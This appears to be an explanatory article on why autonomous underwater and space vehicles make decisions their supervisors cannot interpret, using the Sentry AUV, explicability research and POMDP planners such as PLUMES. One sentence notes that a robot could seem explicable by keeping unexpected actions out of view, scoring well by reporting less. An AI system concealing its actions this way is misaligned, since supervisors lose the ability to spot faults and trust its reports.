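# Why the decisions of autonomous exploration vehicles can be opaque to their supervisors

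## Supervising a vehicle that explores out of sight

An autonomous exploration vehicle is a robot that travels and collects data without a person steering it, usually in places that are difficult or impossible for people to reach, such as the deep sea, the water under polar ice, or the surface of another planet. Its supervisors are responsible for it, monitor it, and sometimes send it commands. They cannot see it, and they receive little data, often late. The vehicle's decisions are opaque when its supervisors cannot tell from the available information why it acts as it does.

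James Kinsey, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's Deep Submergence Laboratory, met this problem while planning how his own vehicles should behave. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who once worked in the same laboratory, tells the story in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). Kinsey described a vehicle that makes its own decisions and, while people are constantly monitoring it, suddenly heads southwest. "Is that a malfunction, or is it a part of the decision tree?" he asked. The decision tree is the set of rules that programmers gave the vehicle for choosing what to do based on its sensor readings. Mindell doesn't link the example to a particular dive. Kinsey was describing what supervisors should expect from the kind of vehicle he had meant to build.

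That vehicle was to find hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seafloor, by following the plumes of fluid that rise from them. *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Environments in Expeditionary Science* (2022) explains why this is hard. A plume has a narrow, chemically rich stem above the vent and, higher up, a vast layer where the fluid has stopped rising and spreads sideways. Tides move the plume and turbulence breaks it up. The vehicle's sensors measure only the water they touch, so a trace of cloudy water may come from a vent just below or one far away. Kinsey began to build probabilistic models of how plumes spread, which the vehicle would use to trace faint detections to their source. *Stochastic Mapping for Chemical Plume Source Localization*, Jakuba's 2007 doctoral thesis at MIT and Woods Hole, had already addressed the same problem. Roughly, such a vehicle keeps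 a probability for each place where a vent might lie, adjusts those probabilities with every reading, and uses them to decide where to go.

Mindell reports that Kinsey came to think the plan had been flawed from the start, for two reasons. The first is that the vehicle may choose badly. Exploration tasks are poorly defined and the sea keeps changing, so whatever engineers program in advance rests on assumptions that may fail at a new site, where people on the ship could see more. The vehicle would need, in Kinsey's words, "a lot of context that may not be available to it." The second reason is opacity. Even if every choice were good, the people on the ship could not tell a clever turn from a breakdown. They also have money at stake, since an autonomous vehicle is far from disposable. This is one engineer's recollection, in a book that argues for keeping people closely involved with their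 machines, but Kinsey was doubting his own project, which gives his testimony some weight.

### Scripts, telemetry and world models

Kinsey's plan called for an adaptive mission, in which the vehicle changes its path or actions in response to what it senses. Most underwater vehicles instead run scripted missions, following a path and actions that engineers fixed before launch. *NemeSys* (2025), a paper on sending new instructions to submerged vehicles, describes existing ones as still working this way, with minimal adaptation to their surroundings. A script can contain a rule such as "stay 60 metres above the bottom," which tells supervisors why the vehicle climbs when it reaches a ridge.

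Supervisors learn about a mission in progress largely from telemetry, the data a vehicle sends about its state and actions. Telemetry might show that the vehicle is heading southwest but not why it chose that heading.

The reason for a vehicle's decision often lies in its world model, its internal description of its surroundings and of how its sensors respond to them. Even a scripted vehicle has a crude world model. Its software may treat the water as still, or a certain echo as the seafloor. A plume-following vehicle needs a far more detailed model that covers where vents might be, which way the current runs, and how a turbidity sensor reads in thin plume water and in stirred-up mud. On a scripted mission, an error in the world model mostly puts the vehicle off position along the correct route, but on an adaptive mission it can also lead the vehicle to choose the wrong route, because the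 model helps to make that choice.

### A routine dive

The autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) Sentry shows what it takes to supervise even a scripted mission. Woods Hole operates it for the National Deep Submergence Facility (NDSF), which serves US ocean scientists. Kinsey led an expedition with it to two vent fields in August 2014. According to NDSF's *AUV Sentry Users Guide* (2018), Sentry is 2.9 metres long, weighs about 1.45 tonnes and can work at depths of up to 6,000 metres. It mostly does systematic surveys but, according to the guide, can manage more adaptive missions in some cases.

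Sentry has no cable to the ship, and its supervisors have no live video. Jason, a remotely operated robot from the same laboratory, does have a cable. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, Mindell (2015) recalls Jason's control room, with a wall of live video, a pilot, an engineer, a navigator, and space for ten or twenty other people who talked constantly about what the cameras showed.

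Lindzey (2020), who was working at sea as a software engineer in January 2020, described a typical dive by the vehicle Sentry in *At Sea With Sentry*. The crew launch Sentry with weights attached, and it sinks at about 0.6 metres a second, so a descent to 4,000 metres takes nearly two hours. When one of its sonars detects the seafloor, Sentry drops the weights, becomes neutrally buoyant and follows its survey lines for eight to twenty hours or more.

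By then it is probably not where its software places it. Before the dive the operators enter the starting point of the survey, and the software takes it that the ship has released the vehicle exactly there. Near the bottom Sentry can measure its own motion with a Doppler velocity log, a sonar that works out speed from the change in pitch of echoes off the seabed. This instrument needs the seabed within about 100 metres. In the middle of the water column Sentry has no good measurement of its drift, and the software simply sets the drift to zero. (Lindzey's comment on that assumption is "Hah.")

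The supervisor on duty, whom the Sentry team calls the watchstander, must correct the error by hand. The ship carries an ultra-short baseline system, or USBL, which uses sound to find the bearing and range of a beacon on the vehicle. Planners put a few right-angle turns at the start of each survey because corners are easy to match. The watchstander compares a corner in the USBL track with the same corner in the track that Sentry reports, calculates the offset between them and transmits it to the vehicle. Sentry then follows its lines to within about ten metres. Without the correction, the whole survey could be hundreds of metres off. Sentry therefore has a wrong world model on every routine dive, but this does little harm because the supervisors know which assumption is false and can measure the error independently.

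In 2020 the team had no good way to send a new plan to the vehicle during a dive. But they could use the same offset to shift the entire survey sideways, and sometimes did so to keep Sentry clear of other equipment in the water.

At the end of its script, Sentry waits in a holding pattern near the seafloor, where it is safer than among waves and ships. When the ship is in position to pick it up, the watchstander sends an acoustic command to release the ascent weights, and the vehicle floats up at about one metre a second. If that command fails, the watchstander can signal separate, battery-powered transponders that release the weights independently. Sentry also drops the weights automatically if its battery falls below 9 percent, a critical program stops running, it runs out of survey lines or a timer expires. It has so many ways to return because, as Lindzey notes, there is only one Sentry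 and replacing it would cost millions.

### What reaches the ship

Seawater absorbs radio and GPS signals within metres, so Sentry and the ship communicate entirely by sound. In Lindzey's account, the vehicle's acoustic modem sent a status message every minute with its depth, altitude above the bottom, heading, speed and estimate of its own position. The watchstander could request more data in 64-byte messages, each about as long as a short sentence, which the engineers had packed by hand for particular purposes. If the altitudes looked odd, the watchstander could request the state of the actuators, the motors that move the fins and drive the vehicle. Another message gave the camera's frame count, which should be rising at the start of a photo survey. The modem could in principle carry about 2,048 bytes in a 15-second transmission, but Lindzey was still writing the software to use that capacity.

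Other underwater vehicles face similar limits. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) describes a fleet of small vehicles with an unreliable acoustic link that carries 30 bytes every four seconds. The operator can so far send only one command, to abort the mission.

When Sentry works far from the ship, the watch may come down to a single number, the distance between them. The ship sends a ping, a beacon on Sentry replies, and the time *t* for the round trip gives the range *r* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of sound in seawater, roughly 1,500 metres a second. The range is a slant distance. If the vehicle is a horizontal distance *x* from the ship and a depth *z* below it, then *r* = √(*x*² + *z*²). A screen plots the replies against time, and a watchstander can read from the trace, as USGS's *DEEP SEARCH 2017* explains, whether Sentry is moving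 away, approaching, descending, ascending or turning. (USGS is the US Geological Survey.)

Suppose the script has Sentry swim one-kilometre lines away from the ship and back at 0.9 metres a second. The range rises on the way out and falls on the way back, so its trace should bend at each turn, about every eighteen and a half minutes. The watchstander checks each bend against a turn in the plan. Lindzey writes that on distant dives the job "can devolve into" this kind of checking.

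It is a good check for so little data, but it depends heavily on the plan. A range doesn't indicate direction, so a vehicle two kilometres northeast of the ship produces the same number as one two kilometres southwest at the same depth. The watchstander settles on northeast because the plan puts the vehicle there and the earlier bends in the trace came on time. On an adaptive mission, there may be no list of turns to compare with the trace. A bend would then show that the vehicle had turned, but it wouldn't answer Kinsey's question.

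The chief scientist may want the ship elsewhere during a dive, which sometimes leaves nobody listening to the vehicle. The 2018 guide states a preference for checking on Sentry at least every six hours when the ship leaves acoustic range, partly because the vehicle could otherwise abort its mission and surface without anyone knowing.

### What has changed since 2020

Sentry now dives for longer. *Sentry Update* (2026), from UNOLS, the organisation that coordinates US academic research ships, reports 801 dives, including recent ones of 30 to 36 hours. Scientists also make more use of the vehicle's link. The larger change is that people have begun to redirect the vehicle during dives.

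Scientists redirected the autonomous underwater vehicle Sentry during its survey of the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island, in August 2023. Preston (2024), in *Data Visualization and Science Watchstand for AUV Sentry Operations*, reports that the cruise received about one message a minute, or some 1,500 in a 24-hour mission. If each message held 64 bytes, a day's worth would total less than 100 kilobytes. The measurements varied from message to message and included turbidity, temperature, oxygen and methane. Preston's software mapped each reading by interpolating between USBL positions. Pairs of scientists kept watch in three shifts beside the Sentry team. They had the vehicle leave its planned path on a long excursion to look for the plume, then compressed the rest of the survey to cover the areas that mattered most. NDSF's *How to catch a plume* adds that they had a forecast of the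 plume's position for every four hours ahead, but describes communication with the vehicle as "minimal."

In September 2024, a test at Vailulu'u, an underwater volcano in American Samoa, gave part of the choice of where to search to an algorithm running on shore rather than on the vehicle. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Autonomous Localization of Seafloor Fluid Flow Sources* describes how Sentry flew a scripted survey while the ship relayed its readings to the computer on shore. The plume-tracing algorithm then picked smaller areas to search next, and navigators on the ship redirected the vehicle. On both dives, the algorithm's choices agreed well with those experienced watchstanders would have made, but this was a modest trial near a vent whose position the team already knew. The link to Sentry also remained fragile on that expedition. Zaccaria's *AUV Sentry on NA165* describes a dive below 5,000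 metres on which the engineers could locate Sentry but received none of its text updates, until they adjusted the settings for later dives.

The supervisors knew why Sentry left its script in 2023 and 2024, because they had given the order, so Kinsey's question did not come up. It may come up later, since the NOAA team plans next to build the algorithm into Sentry's own control system. A student project at the University of Washington gives some idea of what a watchstander might then see. Higgins, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Exploration of Deep-Sea Hydrothermal Plumes*, ran a plume-tracking algorithm in simulation from random starting points. Nearly 60 percent of the runs ended within 200 metres of the vent. Runs that met a misleading offshoot of the plume early on often failed, and from the ship the vehicle would appear to be heading steadily in the wrong direction.

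Supervisors of spacecraft face delays as well as a shortage of data. Sound takes about four seconds to travel the six kilometres between a ship and Sentry at its deepest, which hardly matters to a watchstander. A radio signal from Mars takes between about three and twenty-two minutes, depending on where the planets are, and a command sent in reply takes as long again. Contact is also intermittent. Many missions share the large antennas on Earth, and a rover on Mars usually relays its data through orbiters that pass overhead only at certain times. Its team therefore exchanges data with it in scheduled sessions, and the rover carries out its instructions alone in between. If it changes course just after a session, the team may not find out for hours. When Mindell described the Mars rovers in 2015, the teams on Earth still did all the geology themselves and used the rovers' autonomous features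 only at certain times.

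## What makes a vehicle's decisions opaque

Suppose the vehicle in Kinsey's example turns southwest at two in the afternoon. The watchstander sees the new heading but not the reason for it. An engineer who wrote the planning software guesses that the vehicle has met a plume, but can't be sure. At midnight the crew recover the vehicle and copy its log, which shows a spike in turbidity just before the turn and a jump in the probability of a vent to the southwest. Both of them now know why the vehicle turned because they have more information, although the program was the same all day.

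Opacity therefore depends on a person, a time and the information that person has.

Tying opacity to a person and a time comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at time *t* if X does not know at *t* all of its "epistemically relevant elements." In a mathematical proof, for example, these would be the steps someone must know to see that the theorem is justified. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to X if X, by its nature, could never know all these elements. Simulations are essentially opaque to humans, who cannot check so many calculations.

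Even a perfect communication link would remove only some of the opacity in a vehicle's decisions. A single message about turbidity might have explained the southwest turn. But no amount of telemetry would let a person follow every calculation of a planner that compares thousands of routes.

Taken literally, Humphreys's definition covers too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that it makes even the way books are bound opaque to many people. A scripted dive would also count as opaque, since no watchstander knows every step of the navigation software. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) finds the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" unclear. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulation at a given moment, a scientist may well know them all, and then the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as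 single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This is closer to the watchstander's problem, which is to find out why the vehicle turned rather than to check the arithmetic behind the turn.

Accounts that follow Humphreys usually attribute opacity to a limitation of the person, such as a lack of technical skill. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity has other causes. An acoustic link that loses messages seems a clear example, since a more skilled watchstander would not receive more of them.

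### Four sources of opacity

A vehicle can become more capable without becoming easier to understand. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a machine's ability to take care of itself from its freedom to act without outside control. They write that even when designers match the freedom to the ability, people may not understand the machine well enough to work with it. They use co-author David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do not give people the signals needed to anticipate and direct them. Four things can keep a supervisor from knowing why a vehicle made a decision.

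The observations behind a vehicle's decision may never reach its supervisor. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), most of them at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied how people might operate a future probe to Neptune and its moon Triton. They note that the link to Earth may be too slow to carry the images that an onboard detector analysed, or the full spacecraft state that the planner considered each time it revised the plan. Distance and a slow link are among the main reasons for making a spacecraft autonomous, and they also make its decisions hard to explain.

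The observations may also arrive too late, which matters more when the vehicle cannot wait. According to Castano and colleagues, a lander with a problem typically stops and waits for people on Earth to deal with it. A probe flying past a moon cannot stop, and the mission may be lost if the response is slow. People also need time to read what arrives. A Mars rover's team must review a large amount of complex data before the day's last opportunity to send commands.

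Even a supervisor who receives every reading in time may not know how the vehicle used those readings to make a choice. In one of Castano and colleagues' scenarios, a camera resets while the probe is photographing a ranked list of targets on Triton. The onboard planner now has less time, so it keeps the observations that the mission can make only once and skips some lower-priority ones. A supervisor who doesn't know the ranking may mistake the missing pictures for a failure. Castano and colleagues therefore expect that anyone interpreting the data will need to know in detail what the people who planned the observations intended.

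Finally, many different outcomes may all be correct.

### When many outcomes are correct

A spacecraft with little autonomy usually has one expected behaviour, which follows from the commands that people sent. Castano and colleagues call this behaviour "typically unimodal." The team usually has one prediction to compare with the telemetry, so a departure from it is a warning.

An autonomous spacecraft can respond to the same instructions in many ways. For example, a probe mapping Triton might detect a plume erupting from the surface. It would point both its cameras and a spectrometer at the plume, then rearrange the mapping to lose as little coverage as possible. If a camera reset instead, the software would replan the remaining images to fit the shorter time. If neither happened, the probe would follow its original mapping plan. The team could receive three quite different sets of data from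 a probe that was working properly each time.

Some invented numbers show how much weaker the warning becomes. Suppose a fault develops on 2 percent of dives, and half of these faults take the vehicle off its planned line. In 100,000 dives, 2,000 faults would cause 1,000 departures. If a working scripted vehicle leaves its line on one dive in a thousand, the other 98,000 dives add only 98 departures, so about 91 percent of all departures come from faults. If a working adaptive vehicle leaves its line on 40 percent of dives because it has found something to follow, those 98,000 dives add 39,200 harmless departures, and only about 2.5 percent of all departures come from faults. For the adaptive vehicle, a departure on its own is almost no evidence of a fault.

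Autonomy can also hide a fault. In another scenario, power use rises unexpectedly while the probe is firing its engine. The fault-protection software interrupts a camera observation, and the planner moves it to a later time. Supervisors who saw only that the picture came late could mistake the delay for routine rescheduling and miss the power problem.

The variety of correct outcomes makes a vehicle's decisions harder to understand mainly when combined with the other sources of opacity. A supervisor who had all the vehicle's observations and a copy of its software could usually rerun the decision and find out which choice to expect. Without the observations, the supervisor has to consider every choice that plausible observations could have justified. On a scripted mission, the plan makes up for much of the missing data, so Sentry's watchstander can learn a lot from a single range.

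Castano and colleagues know spacecraft operations well, but their Neptune probe is only a concept, so their argument is a forecast. Still, it is hard to see how an adaptive mission could avoid the problem, since engineers make a vehicle adaptive so that it can respond to things its supervisors could not predict.

### Randomness, complexity and unpredictability

A random choice can be clear to a supervisor. If engineers program a vehicle to pick its next survey line at random and tell the watchstander, the watchstander knows why it picked a given line. A program with no randomness can still make opaque decisions if its inputs never reach the ship.

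A vehicle's decisions can be complex without being opaque. Sentry's navigation and control software performs far more calculations than anyone on the ship could follow, but the watchstander knows that the vehicle climbed because it met a ridge.

A vehicle's decisions are opaque when its supervisors cannot tell why it made them. This is different from being unable to predict them. Nobody may be able to predict when a plume-following vehicle will find a plume, but if the vehicle sends a message with its readings, its supervisors can learn why it turned as soon as it does. Conversely, if a vehicle veered left three hours into every dive, its supervisors would soon learn to predict the turn, perhaps long before they found the cause.

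*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from the motion. The paper's mathematical models of both properties assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Its experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

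Suppose a vehicle has two suspected vents some way ahead, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. The direct course to the left-hand vent is predictable, but at first it looks much like the course to the right-hand one. Swinging wide to the left would show the vehicle's goal earlier, but it would use more battery power and surprise anyone who expected the direct course.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) adds a third term, explicability. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. The paper treats a plan as more predictable when fewer ways of completing it remain. A plan can therefore be explicable but unpredictable, as when three equally short routes lead to the same vent and none would surprise the observer. An inexplicable plan may also be sensible. In the paper's example, a robot takes a longer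 route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, which looks like a poor choice to an observer who doesn't know about that risk.

All three properties depend on what the observer can see. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a robot can remain explicable by keeping its unexpected actions out of sight. This makes explicability a risky goal for telemetry, because a vehicle could score well by reporting less. Most of the cooperative research they review also assumes that the observer can see the whole plan as the robot carries it out, and this is far from true on a ship.

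An observer may also suspect that the robot has malfunctioned. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, include this possibility. In their account, the observer considers several models of how the robot might work, plus an "unknown" model, *M*₀, which covers malfunctions and anything else the observer hasn't thought of. *M*₀ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. After the observer has seen the behaviour *τ*, its explicability *E* is proportional to the probability that remains with the known models:

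*E*(*τ*) ∝ Σ *P*(*M* | *τ*), summed over every model *M* except *M*₀.

A movement meant to reveal the robot's goal can therefore backfire if it is too strange, because the observer may turn to *M*₀ instead. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this online with drawings of an office robot. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, but might also have other tasks. One group saw a roundabout route that ruled out the mail and so, on older definitions of legibility, pointed clearly to the coffee. Of the 30 people in that group, 27 answered that the robot was going for neither. In the group that saw a more natural route to the coffee, 28 of 31 identified the goal. The groups were small and the drawings simple, but a vehicle that swung wide to signal its goal might well have the same effect on a crew already worried about a breakdown.

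A decision can be explicable, in that it matches what a supervisor expects, and still be opaque. By Sreedharan and colleagues' definition, behaviour that fits two known models of the robot can be just as explicable as behaviour that fits only one. If a southwest heading suits both a plume search and an early return to the ship, the watchstander may not be surprised by it but still doesn't know the reason for it. Behaviour can also match a supervisor's expectations when their model of the robot is wrong, so a supervisor who isn't surprised may be confidently mistaken.

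### When a simplified model is good enough

Supervisors can't keep a vehicle's whole program in mind, so they rely on a simplified model of it. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal test of whether such a model is adequate. An analyst describes the machine's possible states, the user's model of them, the events the user can see, and the distinctions the user must make for the task. The analyst then starts the machine and the model together, applies the same events to both, and lists every pair (*q*, *u*) they can reach, where *q* is the machine's state and *u* is the state in the user's model.

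Let *c*(*q*) be the category the machine is actually in, such as "surveying," and let *d*(*u*) be the category the user believes it is in. The model is adequate only if *c*(*q*) = *d*(*u*) for every pair on the list. It must also include every relevant change the user can trigger and exclude any change the machine cannot make.

One example is a vehicle that follows survey lines and may make one detour per dive, which it starts when it gets a strong turbidity reading. Its program has three states: surveying with the detour still available, detouring, and surveying with the detour used up. The watchstander's model of the vehicle has two states, because the watchstander knows only that it leaves its line after a strong reading and later comes back. The ship receives a message after each strong reading and at the end of a detour. From these messages, the watchstander has to know whether the vehicle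 is surveying or detouring.

| Event | Vehicle's program | Watchstander's model |
|---|---|---|
| Survey starts | Surveying, detour available | Surveying |
| Strong reading | Detouring | Detouring |
| Detour ends | Surveying, detour used up | Surveying |
| Strong reading | Surveying, detour used up | Detouring |

The model's prediction is wrong at the second strong reading. The watchstander expects a detour, but the vehicle stays on its line, so the watchstander may suspect a fault when the vehicle is working correctly. Adding a third state, for when the vehicle has already used its detour, would make the model adequate. The model would still leave out nearly everything in the program, including how the vehicle filters its sensor readings and controls its fins, but these omissions do no harm as long as the model still correctly predicts how the vehicle will carry out the task.

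The test also suggests an answer to Beisbart's objection. For a supervisor, the relevant elements of a program are those whose omission would make the model wrong about something the supervisor needs to know.

Sometimes a watchstander can't work out what the vehicle is doing, however good their model of it is. If the ship received no message or other sign that a detour had ended, the messages it did have would fit both a vehicle that was still detouring and one that had resumed its survey. Better training for the watchstander wouldn't help, because the interface doesn't provide the information needed to distinguish the two.

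Degani and Heymann applied their method to the autopilot of a commercial aircraft, which has a limited number of modes. An adaptive vehicle's exact route may depend on probabilities that change with every reading, so the method suits the vehicle's modes better than its path. The method also compares the user's model of the machine with the engineers' description of it, so it can't reveal a breakdown that the description leaves out.

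### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a vehicle with a very simple program and a very poor link to its ship. Its one rule is to turn into the current if turbidity rises above a certain level, and otherwise to stay on the line. The watchstander knows the rule, but the ship can only locate the vehicle and receives none of its text messages, as happened on one of Sentry's dives below 5,000 metres. If the track bends into the current, the vehicle may have followed its rule or a fin may have jammed. The turn is opaque to the watchstander until the crew can read the log. One extra bit of telemetry, sent whenever the rule took effect, would remove most of the opacity, although it wouldn't show whether the turbidity sensor was right.

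The other case is a planner that compares thousands of simulated routes but can choose only among three options that the engineers announced in advance. The vehicle may continue its line, circle the strongest reading or return to the ship, and it sends a code for its choice. No person could check all the planner's calculations, so Humphreys would call it essentially opaque. But the watchstander knows what the vehicle is doing, and a model with three states would pass Degani and Heymann's test for that task. Any movement that doesn't match the option the vehicle reported is a warning, much as it would be on a scripted mission.

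Supervisors can tell from the code how the vehicle will move, but not why the planner chose to circle instead of finishing the survey. The code is enough for a watchstander who only needs to keep other equipment out of the vehicle's way, but a chief scientist deciding whether to overrule the vehicle may need to know what it found.

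## How an exploring vehicle chooses its course

A vehicle searching for a vent has to move before it knows where the vent is. Any course brings it closer to some of the vent's possible locations and determines which readings it gets next, and planning software weighs both effects.

Engineers often treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the vehicle cannot measure its whole situation directly. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the next action. *Robotic Planning under Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Environments for Expeditionary Science* (Preston, Michel and colleagues, 2022) describes a scientific expedition as a POMDP.

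A state *s* is a complete description of one possible situation, including the positions of the vehicle and the vent and the direction of the current. An action *a* is something the vehicle can do next, such as swimming 500 metres southwest. After each action the vehicle receives an observation *z*, such as a turbidity reading. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number that represents how much an action is worth in a given state. Engineers use it to define the task, for example by awarding a point for every sample of plume water. The model also includes the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state.

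Since the vehicle doesn't know the true state, it keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every possible state. Its policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. Two identical vehicles in the same spot can therefore head in different directions if they have had different readings.

### One reading and a turn southwest

Suppose a vent lies either north of the vehicle, with probability 0.7, or southwest of it, with probability 0.3. The vehicle heads for the more likely location, so it starts north. On the way, its chemical sensor may pick up a signal. The probability of this is 0.8 if the vent lies southwest and 0.2 if it lies north.

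After the sensor picks up the signal, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each place. This is the place's old probability times the probability of the signal there, divided by the sum of this product for both places.

*P*(southwest | signal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Southwest is now the likelier place, and the vehicle turns.

A supervisor on the ship has the same algorithm and starting probabilities but never received the message with the reading. The supervisor's calculation still gives north a probability of 0.7, so the supervisor expects the vehicle to keep going north. Neither the algorithm nor the supervisor has made an error.

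The signal had a probability of 0.38 before the dive, so a careful supervisor could have expected a working vehicle to turn southwest on 38 percent of such dives, even though north is the best single prediction.

### Why a useful detour can look aimless

The vehicle in this example only reacts to readings that it happens to get. A planner that looks ahead can also send it somewhere in order to get a reading. Preston and colleagues give the standard equation for the value of a belief, here in slightly simplified notation:

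*V*ₕ(*b*) = maxₐ { E[*R*(*s*, *a*)] + γ ∫ *P*(*z* | *b*, *a*) *V*ₕ₋₁(*b*ᵃᶻ) d*z* }

*V*ₕ(*b*) is the total reward the vehicle can expect from belief *b* if it makes the best possible choice now and at each of the next *h* decisions. The symbol maxₐ means that the planner calculates the expression in braces for every action *a* and keeps the highest result. E[*R*(*s*, *a*)] is the expected immediate reward, averaged over the states *s* according to their probabilities in *b*.

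The rest of the expression accounts for future rewards. *P*(*z* | *b*, *a*) is the probability of observing *z* after taking action *a*, and *b*ᵃᶻ is the belief that Bayes' rule would then produce. *V*ₕ₋₁(*b*ᵃᶻ) is the value of continuing from that new belief with one fewer decision left. The integral averages this value over all possible observations. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the last decision, when *h* = 0, only the immediate reward remains.

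Suppose the vehicle has not yet taken a reading and its battery allows only one trip to a possible vent. Finding the vent earns a reward of 1, and missing it earns nothing. The vehicle can leave at once, or it can first visit a spot to the east where currents bring together water from both places. There it can test for the same chemical signal, with the same probabilities as before.

Going north at once has an expected reward of 0.7, and going southwest has 0.3. Going east brings no immediate reward, but the vehicle has a 0.38 chance of finding the signal there, in which case it will go southwest with a 0.63 chance of success. If it finds no signal, which has probability 0.62, the chance that the vent lies north rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and it will go north. The expected reward after the detour is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.90, or about 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.95 this becomes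 0.76, which is still more than 0.7, so the planner sends the vehicle east.

The vehicle goes east, even though its planner assigns zero probability to a vent there, because the reading could change its next choice. If it would go north whatever it found, the detour would be useless. A watchstander who assumed that the vehicle always heads for the most likely vent would find this course baffling, even with a full printout of the planner's probabilities.

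The choice also depends on the planner's discount factor, which nobody can see from the vehicle's track. If the factor were below 0.875, the same planner with the same belief would go straight north.

In real water the planner can't solve the equation exactly. Positions and readings vary continuously, and every possible reading leads to a new belief from which the planner must consider every action again. Even with ten actions and five distinguishable readings, looking five decisions ahead produces more than 300 million sequences of actions and readings. Engineers therefore use approximations, and a supervisor who wants to reproduce a decision must know these approximations too.

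### PLUMES: searching for the strongest signal

*Information-Guided Robotic Maximum Seek-and-Sample in Partially Observable Continuous Environments* (Flaspohler, Preston and colleagues, 2019) presents one such approximation, a planner called PLUMES. It tries to find the place where a quantity is highest and take as many samples there as possible. In a vent search, that place would be the chemically rich stem of the plume.

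PLUMES represents its belief as a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a quantity that varies smoothly from place to place. For every location *x*, the model gives a best estimate *μ*(*x*) and a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The uncertainty is small near a measurement and grows with distance.

PLUMES chooses each action with a tree search. It picks one of about ten short paths, draws a plausible set of readings for that path from the Gaussian process, updates the belief as if the readings were real, and then picks another path. In the simulated trials, it looked up to five actions ahead and ran 250 of these imagined sequences for each decision, concentrating on the paths that had scored well so far. The vehicle then carried out whichever first action the search had tried most often, took real readings and began again.

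Scoring these imagined missions is difficult. The scientists only want samples from close to the highest point, so a reward that counted nothing else would give almost every path zero and leave the planner without guidance. PLUMES uses an information reward instead:

*R̃*(*b*, *x*) = *I*({*x*, *Z*}; *Z*ₘₐₓ | *b*)

Here *Z* is the reading the vehicle would get at *x*, and *Z*ₘₐₓ is the unknown highest value in the area. *I* is their mutual information, the average amount by which learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other.

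Early in a mission, this reward is high where the vehicle has little data, so the vehicle may leave the site of a promising reading and cross to an unexplored part of the map. As the uncertainty shrinks, the reward concentrates around the likely peak and the vehicle stays there. An observer who sees hours of wandering followed by hours of circling might suspect that the software had changed.

A common alternative, the upper confidence bound, scores each place as *μ*(*x*) + √*β* *σ*(*x*), where *β* sets how much the planner favours uncertain places. Flaspohler and colleagues found that it tends to keep a vehicle visiting every high area even after it is fairly clear which is highest. The University of Washington students used this rule in their simulated search for a vent. Higgins and colleagues report that 50 runs starting 3,000 metres away finished an average of 558 metres from the vent,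 and the best 25 averaged 129 metres.

PLUMES's own simulations consisted of 50 trials, each with 200 metres of travel and a sample every half metre. PLUMES took a median of 199 samples close to the peak, compared with 171 for a tree search using the upper confidence bound, 148 for a planner using the same bound without looking ahead, and 27 for a back-and-forth "lawnmower" survey. It didn't produce a significantly better map of the whole area than the others, so its advantage was in finding the peak and staying there.

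There is much less evidence from field trials. On a reef in Barbados, a one-metre surface vehicle used PLUMES to look for the shallowest coral head in an area 50 metres square. It took 524 samples near the target, against 63 for a lawnmower survey, but the team had time for only one run of each. The vehicle had GPS, and the team had tuned the Gaussian process on a dense survey from the day before. A vehicle looking for an undiscovered vent would have neither GPS nor such a survey.

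PLUMES decisions are also harder to reproduce because the search uses random draws. A supervisor with every reading and a copy of the software might still get a different action unless the vehicle had logged the seed of its random number generator.

### PHUMES: forecasting the plume between dives

A Gaussian process can describe many quantities but does not include the physics of plumes. The same researchers built a more specialised belief model, called PHUMES, for a November 2021 expedition to the Guaymas Basin in the Gulf of California. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Preston, 2023) describes how PHUMES worked with a planner called PHORTEX on four dives by Sentry near a vent about 1,850 metres down.

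The software first used readings from six kinds of sensor to classify water as plume or not. Each sensor that detected something unusual added one or two points, and a total of at least four out of ten counted as plume water. PHUMES then used equations for how hot fluid rises, mixes with seawater and bends in a current. Some quantities in the equations were uncertain, such as the area of the vent and the speed of the fluid leaving it, so PHUMES drew many combinations of values that fitted the detections. It calculated a plume for each combination and combined the plumes into a forecast of where plume water was likely to be at each hour.

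Measurements from other equipment helped narrow the possibilities. Video from the remotely operated robot Jason suggested a vent area of about 1.7 square metres and a fluid speed of 0.7 metres a second. After training on Sentry's detections, PHUMES estimated 0.82 square metres and 0.58 metres a second. Its forecast also matched a layer of cloudy water that the ship's instruments found at 100 and 600 metres from the vent.

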